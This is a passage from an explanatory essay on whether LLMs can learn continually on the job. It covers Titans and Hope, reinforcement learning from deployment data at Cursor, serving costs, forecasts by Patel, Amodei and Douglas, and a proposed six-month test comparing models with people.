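The gradient ∇ℓ shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. It is usually larger for surprising text, so such text changes M the most. θ sets the size of the change, η carries some of the previous change forward, and α makes old memories fade. During training before release, the system learns how to set these three quantities for different inputs, and in that sense it learns what to remember. The main network stays frozen after release.

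The same group's Nested Learning work, from late 2025, extends the idea to much more of the network. Ordinary LLMs adapt instantly to the text in their context, but their weights never change during use. A design called Hope uses layers that update at various rates between these extremes, so that faster layers can learn new information and slower ones can preserve it.

"Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?" summarises the tests. After extra training for the task, the largest Titans model (760 million parameters) stayed above 90% accuracy on questions about facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Hope reached similar accuracy with ten million tokens. In another experiment, the researchers put Hope's multi-speed layers into an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had it learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, one after the other. With ordinary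 in-context learning, the model lost the first language when it learned the second. With three speeds of memory, it did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

The language test is the most relevant, because it measures whether new learning destroys old learning, but it covers only two languages. The questions about long texts show that a model can find facts in its recent reading, but not that it gets better at a job over months. The largest version of Hope that the researchers trained from scratch was also small, with 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the biggest networks.

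Serving such models to the public would be expensive even if they worked at full size. Companies keep the price of LLMs down by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel reported an estimate that one large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to use its hardware efficiently. A person with a private set of weights might therefore pay a hundred times as much for the same computation. A company with thousands of employees could send enough requests to run its own version efficiently, so it might get a continually learning model years before individuals do.

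### Learning from users

Reinforcement learning on deployment data trains a model through everyday use. The model acts, people accept or correct the result, and the developer rewards whatever worked. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model this way and releasing new versions several times a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

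This is a real product that learns from its work and has a very large number of users. Autocomplete is unusually well suited to the method because programmers accept or ignore each suggestion within seconds, and the company receives hundreds of millions of requests a day. The model also learns from all users together rather than adapting to each one. Patel's editor, by contrast, would have to improve after a handful of vague remarks from one person.

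Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik think developers need an entirely different design. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes their March 2026 paper, which proposes three connected parts. System A would learn by observing, System B would learn by acting, and System M would decide what to focus on and when to switch between them. Human engineers now make most of those decisions. The researchers would develop System M by simulating millions of lifetimes and keeping the versions that learned best. They acknowledge that this would require very fast, realistic simulators and an unprecedented amount of computation.

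On the scale of support for a mechanism, the proposals stand roughly as follows.

| Mechanism | Support so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | Success in ordinary use, for facts and instructions | Skills that are hard to put into words |
| Updating selected weights | Ordinary use for occasional customisation, a small case for repeated updates | Long sequences of updates to a large, general model |
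| Titans and Hope | Success on a small case | Full-sized models, and learning that lasts for months |
| Reinforcement learning on deployment data | Success in ordinary use, for code suggestions | Broad skills with slow or vague feedback |
| Systems A, B and M | Proposed mechanism | A working system |

No entry is a demonstrated mechanism for what Patel described. But researchers know what causes forgetting and can reduce it in small models, which is much better than having no proposal at all. Learning from scarce feedback is less certain. Counting years of failure doesn't help much with the forecast because the estimate depends on the starting date. Laplace's rule gives about a 12% chance of success within five years if we count from 1989 and 50% if we count from the release of ChatGPT.

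### Did 2026 bring a solution?

Douglas's prediction does not appear to have come true. On 7 August 2026 Patel was still writing about what would happen "once we have continual learning", and since then no leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps learning from its own work. The problem remains unsolved by Patel's standard, which is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences as well as a person would.

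A weak enough standard would make the prediction true almost immediately. On 29 January 2026 the start-up Datawizz (2026) announced a product called Continuous Learning. It turns records of a model's use into training data and tests each update before release, and the company describes it as "configurable, not always-on". This is a well-organised form of periodic retraining, and the announcement includes no results. Cursor's autocomplete fits the name better, but it was already in use before 2026.

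In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thought that the leading companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. If he is right, the limitation will be overcome gradually, with no clear date when it ends.

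The lack of a public release is only moderate evidence against Douglas. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, so a method that worked by the end of the year might not be visible until well into 2027. Companies also have reasons to hold back a model that learns from its users. Some users would try to teach it to misbehave, and developers' safety tests mostly assume that the weights won't change after testing. But Douglas predicted that the problem would be solved, and that prediction shouldn't be counted as correct without public evidence of a solution.

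### Getting by without it

Amodei's stronger argument is that continual learning may not matter much. In 2025 he asked his interviewer to imagine ten million Nobel prizewinners who could never absorb another textbook. He argued that they would be limited in strange ways but would still make many discoveries in biology. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI similarly writes in *Transformer* that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

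None of this makes the limitation temporary. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he believes that LLMs could transform the world without continual learning, but also that it is "not solved… yet". Engineers did not solve flapping by building aeroplanes that fly without it, and LLMs that transformed the world without continual learning would likewise leave that problem unsolved.

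The evidence that workarounds are enough comes mostly from programming. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that users of Claude Code seldom complain about its unfamiliarity with their code. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of what previous workers have learned. Amodei replied that this proved his point, since the model had done in its context window what takes a new employee months. Both are right about programming, but they disagree about how many other jobs have, or could have, such a record. For example, an experienced editor may be unable to explain why one clip is funnier than another, even though the company can write down its style guide.

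Amodei also expects context windows to grow until they hold most of what a worker needs to know. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't hold 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime. At three words to every four tokens, that is about 133 million tokens, or 67 times the 2 million in the largest windows when Transformer surveyed them. In a standard LLM, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the length, and a window 67 times as long needs about 4,400 times as much. Forms of attention that need less computation would reduce the figure. Amodei calls this an engineering problem, which may be true, but it is a very large one. Patel pointed out that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. He added that users report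 worse results when the windows are very full.

Greenblatt suspects that developers will make up for models' slow learning by having them practise on far more examples than any person sees. Every copy of a model then has the skill it learned. He thinks AI may fully automate AI research before it can learn as much from each example as the best human learners do. In that case, most of the predictions people have based on this limitation might fail while the limitation remains.

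### A test that would settle it

Employers could test these claims directly by giving the same job for six months to a model that keeps learning, a frozen copy of that model with the best available notes and context window, and a newly hired person. All three would receive the same feedback. Each month they would do new tasks that came up after the model's release, and both copies of the model would repeat a set of older tests from outside the job. The employer would also record what each one costs.

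Patel's version of the problem would be solved if, in several quite different jobs, the learning model improved about as much as the person, clearly beat its frozen copy and kept its scores on the older tests. Amodei and Douglas would have been right that it could be solved, though Douglas would have missed his date unless this happened in 2026. If the frozen copy also kept up with the person, the workarounds would be good enough for those jobs, and few employers would pay for anything more.

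The test would favour Sutskever, Tworek and LeCun if both copies stopped improving after a few weeks while the person kept getting better, and if this recurred over several generations of models despite serious work on each of the mechanisms above. That result would be strong evidence that LLMs cannot learn on the job the way people do. If a system with a different design then passed the test, it would show that the limitation came from the method.
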